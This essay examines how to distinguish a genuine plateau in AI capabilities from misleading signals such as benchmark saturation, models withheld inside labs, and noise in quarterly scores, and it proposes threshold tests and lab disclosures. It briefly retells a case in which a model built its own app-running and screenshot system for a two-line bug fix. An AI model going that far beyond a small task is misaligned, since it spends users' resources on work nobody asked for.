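Inputs could also stop growing because buyers no longer want to pay for more. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models with aircraft, using an example from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for years. Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 was a side project. About 60 years later, airliners still resemble the 747. Supersonic aircraft could halve the time of an Atlantic crossing, but that was not worth the loud booms and the high cost of building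 and flying them.

Concorde flew at supersonic speeds for almost three decades. Speeds plateaued because supersonic flight was expensive and inconvenient, not because engineers couldn't make planes go faster. Raffel suspects that language models could plateau for the same reasons, and cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training leading models rises about fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months.

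At these rates, the leading model in two years would cost 25 times as much to train as today's, while a new model at today's level would need only an eighth of the compute. If compute prices stayed the same, the leading model would therefore cost 200 times as much to train as the new model at today's level. Raffel doubts that many uses would justify the extra cost, and asks whether a model needs to be able to settle Erdős's conjectures to provide a taco recipe. He also retells Simon Willison's story of asking Claude Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots before it made a two-line change.

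The comparison with aircraft fits short tasks well but long tasks less well. A faster aircraft saves a passenger a few hours, but a slower one still completes the trip. A somewhat more reliable model may complete a long task that the older one almost never finishes, so the older model is no substitute at any price. AI companies also use their own models for research, which gives them a reason to build better ones even if ordinary customers would not pay for them. Better methods can also sometimes improve a model without making it larger, as Anthropic probably showed with Opus 5.5.

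In a plateau of this kind, customers would move to cheaper models soon after each release, and developers would stop building larger ones even though small training runs still predicted that a larger model would be better.

### Falling returns

Detecting falling returns requires comparing loss with compute rather than with dates. OpenAI's flat losses before 2026 could mean that useful inputs had stalled, as gw argues, or that scale was no longer bringing improvement, as critics thought at the time. The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for would help distinguish the two. The points would cluster near GPT-4's compute if inputs had stalled, whereas if returns had fallen, they would extend to much higher compute and loss would fall less than the scaling law predicts.

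Loss can also flatten exactly as the scaling law predicts, because little remains above the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove. In principle, a lab can calculate how close it is from three training runs. Suppose each run uses ten times the compute of the one before, and the losses are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.73 (invented numbers). The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.07, which is 70% as much. If each further increase also lowers it by 70% as much as the one before, the loss will fall by another 0.16 in total, so the irreducible loss is about 0.57.

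The trouble is that a tiny change in one measurement moves the answer a long way.

| Loss of the third run | Estimated floor | Improvement still available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

A lab with all its own data might therefore still not know whether pretraining was close to its limit. More runs at widely spaced amounts of compute would narrow the estimate, but labs also change their methods between large runs, which shifts the curve. A loss close to the floor would not prove that ability had stopped growing, because a small reduction in errors per step can greatly increase success on long tasks.

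Returns from reinforcement learning would be falling if the performance at which training levels off stopped rising from one model to the next, even as developers used stronger base models, harder problems and longer answers. A single curve that levels off is not enough evidence, since it covers only one model and one set of problems.

A slowdown could also mean that the one-time boost from scaling up RL had ended. A commenter in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that, if the boost ends soon, it will have put time horizons less than a year ahead of the older trend. Someone who had taken the fast period as normal would see a sharp slowdown, though models would still be improving as quickly as they did before 2024.

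### Measures that stop measuring

When every leading model scores 98% on a benchmark, the results can look like a plateau. If newer models do clearly better than older ones on a harder test, they have improved. Lorica notes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. One advantage of loss is that models cannot reach a perfect score on it.

Indices that combine many benchmarks avoid the ceiling, but a bend in one may partly result from its scale. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The post also says that the speedup of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, could be an artefact that the two measures share. For the same reason,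 if both levelled off together, that would not be two independent confirmations of a plateau.

Time horizons are also an uneven scale for ability. Models' horizons rose quickly through the easy range below 30 minutes, but if difficulty rises more steeply among tasks that take weeks, horizons will grow more slowly even with steady gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of human time against difficulty for AI, particularly when researchers add longer tasks.

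### Models that stay inside the labs

The most likely false sign of a plateau in 2027 would come from companies choosing to slow down or keep models private. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

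A short delay in training has little effect on the long-run trend. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if progress slipped by the full six weeks, that would leave an index that rises 15 points a year only 1.7 points behind, which is less than the usual difference between consecutive releases.

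Withholding finished models could have a much larger effect on public scores. Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the strongest can be released safely. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could mislead outsiders. It assumes that the best internal model improves steadily by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. The lab at first releases its models two months after finishing them. The wait then lengthens to eight months, and finally the lab catches up.

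| Month | Best internal score | Delay before release | Best public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180.0 | 2 months | 177.5 |
| 3 | 183.8 | 5 months | 177.5 |
| 6 | 187.5 | 8 months | 177.5 |
| 9 | 191.3 | 8 months | 181.3 |
| 12 | 195.0 | 2 months | 192.5 |

Someone who followed only the public scores would see no progress for six months, then a rise of more than 11 points in a single quarter. They might conclude that progress had hit a plateau and then suddenly accelerated, although the lab's rate of progress never changed.

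Loss could also stay flat because labs agreed to limit it. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would not go below an agreed loss until their ability to monitor AI behavior reached a stated milestone. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's warning that labs under such a limit would scale up RL instead. Capability scores would then rise while loss stayed level, as happened at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, but this time the labs would be holding loss level deliberately.

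Larsen and colleagues point out that progress would also continue out of sight, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit prevented them from using in full. If the labs later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, capabilities could catch up very quickly, perhaps to something close to the original trend. Small experiments would distinguish such a pause from a real plateau, because they would keep producing better results with the same compute.

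### Why three flat months say little

Releases arrive irregularly, and some models are better than others for reasons that do not last. The larger these differences are compared with the trend, the longer a flat period must be to count as evidence of a plateau.

Suppose, for illustration, that an index rises 15 points a year and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of models score within 3 points of the trend. An observer measures progress over a period by subtracting the score of a model released at the start from the score of one released at the end. Both scores contain scatter, so the difference has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points.

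The expected rise over three months is 3.75 points, which is less than 4.2, so the newer model will often score no higher than the older one by chance.

| Time between the two models | Expected rise | Chance of no rise if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 19% |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 4% |
| 9 months | 11.25 points | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 15 points | 0.02% |

The 19% is the chance of a false alarm in a single quarter chosen in advance, but people would announce a plateau after any flat quarter, so false alarms would be more common. With one release every three months and steady growth, the chance that at least one of a year's four quarters is flat or down is about 63%. Commentators who judged progress by the latest quarter could therefore declare a plateau in most years.

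A flat year is much stronger evidence of a plateau than three flat months. If progress had stopped completely, the newer model would have a 50% chance of failing to beat the older one, however long the gap between them. Someone who gave a plateau a 10% probability should raise that to about 23% after three flat months, and to more than 99% after twelve.

A partial slowdown takes longer to confirm. If growth fell from 15 points a year to 7.5, the slope of a line fitted to one year of quarterly releases would have a standard error of about 3.8 points a year, so the slower rate would be only about two standard errors below the old one. With two years of releases, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 and the difference would be clear.

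A faster trend makes a halt easier to detect. dprkay estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have recently risen by about 29 points a year. At that pace, and with the same scatter, the chance of a flat quarter falls from 19% to about 4%. Real data require more caution than the example, because scatter is rarely independent. Several releases from one lab may share a base model, so one disappointing pretraining run can lower the scores of all of them.

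### Tests with thresholds

People who disagree about whether capabilities have plateaued could decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. The tests below are proposals that no lab or institute has adopted, and others could reasonably choose stricter or looser thresholds.

| Measure | Setup | Result that would indicate a plateau | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The lab registers a forecast for a stated amount of compute before each large run | Two runs in a row achieve only the loss forecast for a third of their compute | Two runs and at least 12 months |
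| ECI | Best score at each lab, with unreleased models included | The best score rises by less than 6 points | 24 months |
| Open problems | A fixed list of 1,000 unsolved problems, one prompt and one budget | A new model solves no more of the leftover problems than the old model does on a second run | Two model generations and at least 12 months |
| Cyber ranges | A new range that no current model completes, with 20 runs per model and a fixed token limit | Every lab's best model completes fewer than 5 of 20 runs, and the average number of steps rises by less than a tenth | 12 months |

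The loss test measures the miss in compute because losses on different text are not comparable. For a forecast of 0.76, a miss equal to a factor of three in compute would mean an actual loss 0.03 to 0.08 higher, depending on the floor. Careful teams can forecast much more precisely than that, as Marin did. The test requires two runs because a single bad result may come from a programming error or a poor batch of data.

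The ECI threshold has to distinguish a plateau from a return to the pre-2024 pace of roughly 7 points a year. At that pace, the index would rise about 14 points in two years, and with the scatter in the illustration, it would rise by less than 6 only about 3% of the time. A rise of less than 5 points in one year could serve as an earlier warning. This would happen by chance about 2% of the time at the current pace of 14 points a year, but in about a third of years at the older pace.

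A slowdown in the index should also pass the same kinds of checks that Epoch AI applied to the speedup. Its researchers prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Less frequent releases can likewise look like a slowdown. The researchers also left out one model at a time to see whether the conclusion changed. Each lab also needs its own trend line, because the combined frontier can hide a halt at one lab or make one lab's slowdown look industry-wide.

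The number of open problems solved per month would be a poor test of a plateau. If models solve 32 of 100 famous problems in six months and the rest are equally hard, the same success rate produces about 22 solutions in the next six months and 15 in the six after that. The remaining problems are probably harder, so the real decline would be steeper. Running the old model again on the problems given to the new one corrects for this, because both then attempt the same set. It also shows whether new solutions come from a better model or just from a second attempt. The comparison should exclude problems whose solutions have become public.

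A cyber range has to be hard, but not so hard that it can't show progress. If a model used to reach step 5 of a 40-step attack and now reaches step 20, it has improved a lot, but its success rate is still zero, so the test counts steps as well as completed runs. Twenty runs are enough for the threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would complete fewer than five of them only 0.6% of the time. The range should include active defenders, because AISI's existing ranges had none, which made them easier than real networks.

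No single test would be enough to establish a plateau. In OpenAI's flat years, a loss test might well have indicated one while capability kept rising, and in 2026 loss fell faster but the capability indices did not speed up to match. A plateau in capability should appear in the ECI and in at least one fixed set of hard tasks, at more than one lab. If loss also missed its forecasts, the likely cause would be falling returns to pretraining, whereas a problem in later training would be more likely if loss still met them.

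### What the labs would have to publish

Outsiders can estimate chip sales and run cyber ranges on public models, but they cannot carry out the most important comparisons. For those, each leading lab would have to publish:

- the training compute of every base model and the date when its training ended;
- the loss forecast before each large run and the loss achieved, per byte of text, on ordinary prose as well as code;
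- the loss of a small reference model that the lab retrains every six months with its latest methods and the same compute;
- the amounts of fresh human text, repeated text and model-written text in the training data;
- the compute spent on RL, with scores under a fixed limit on output;
- the scores of unreleased models, with dates;
- the full list of open problems and security tests attempted, with failures included.

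The reference model would separate the effects of better methods from those of greater scale. The data that Davidson asks companies to release is meant to do the same. A second reference model, trained with perhaps a hundred times the compute, would help reveal methods that improve results only in larger runs.

Labs have commercial reasons not to publish these figures. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, and exact compute and data figures would reveal more. But some of the comparisons do not require publication. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring every company's loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes auditors who work inside the labs and verify measurements on models that outsiders cannot use. Such an auditor could keep the figures secret and announce only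 whether a run had met its forecast and whether internal scores were still rising when public ones had stopped. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest precedent, although Anthropic's redactions prevented readers from checking much of the reasoning.
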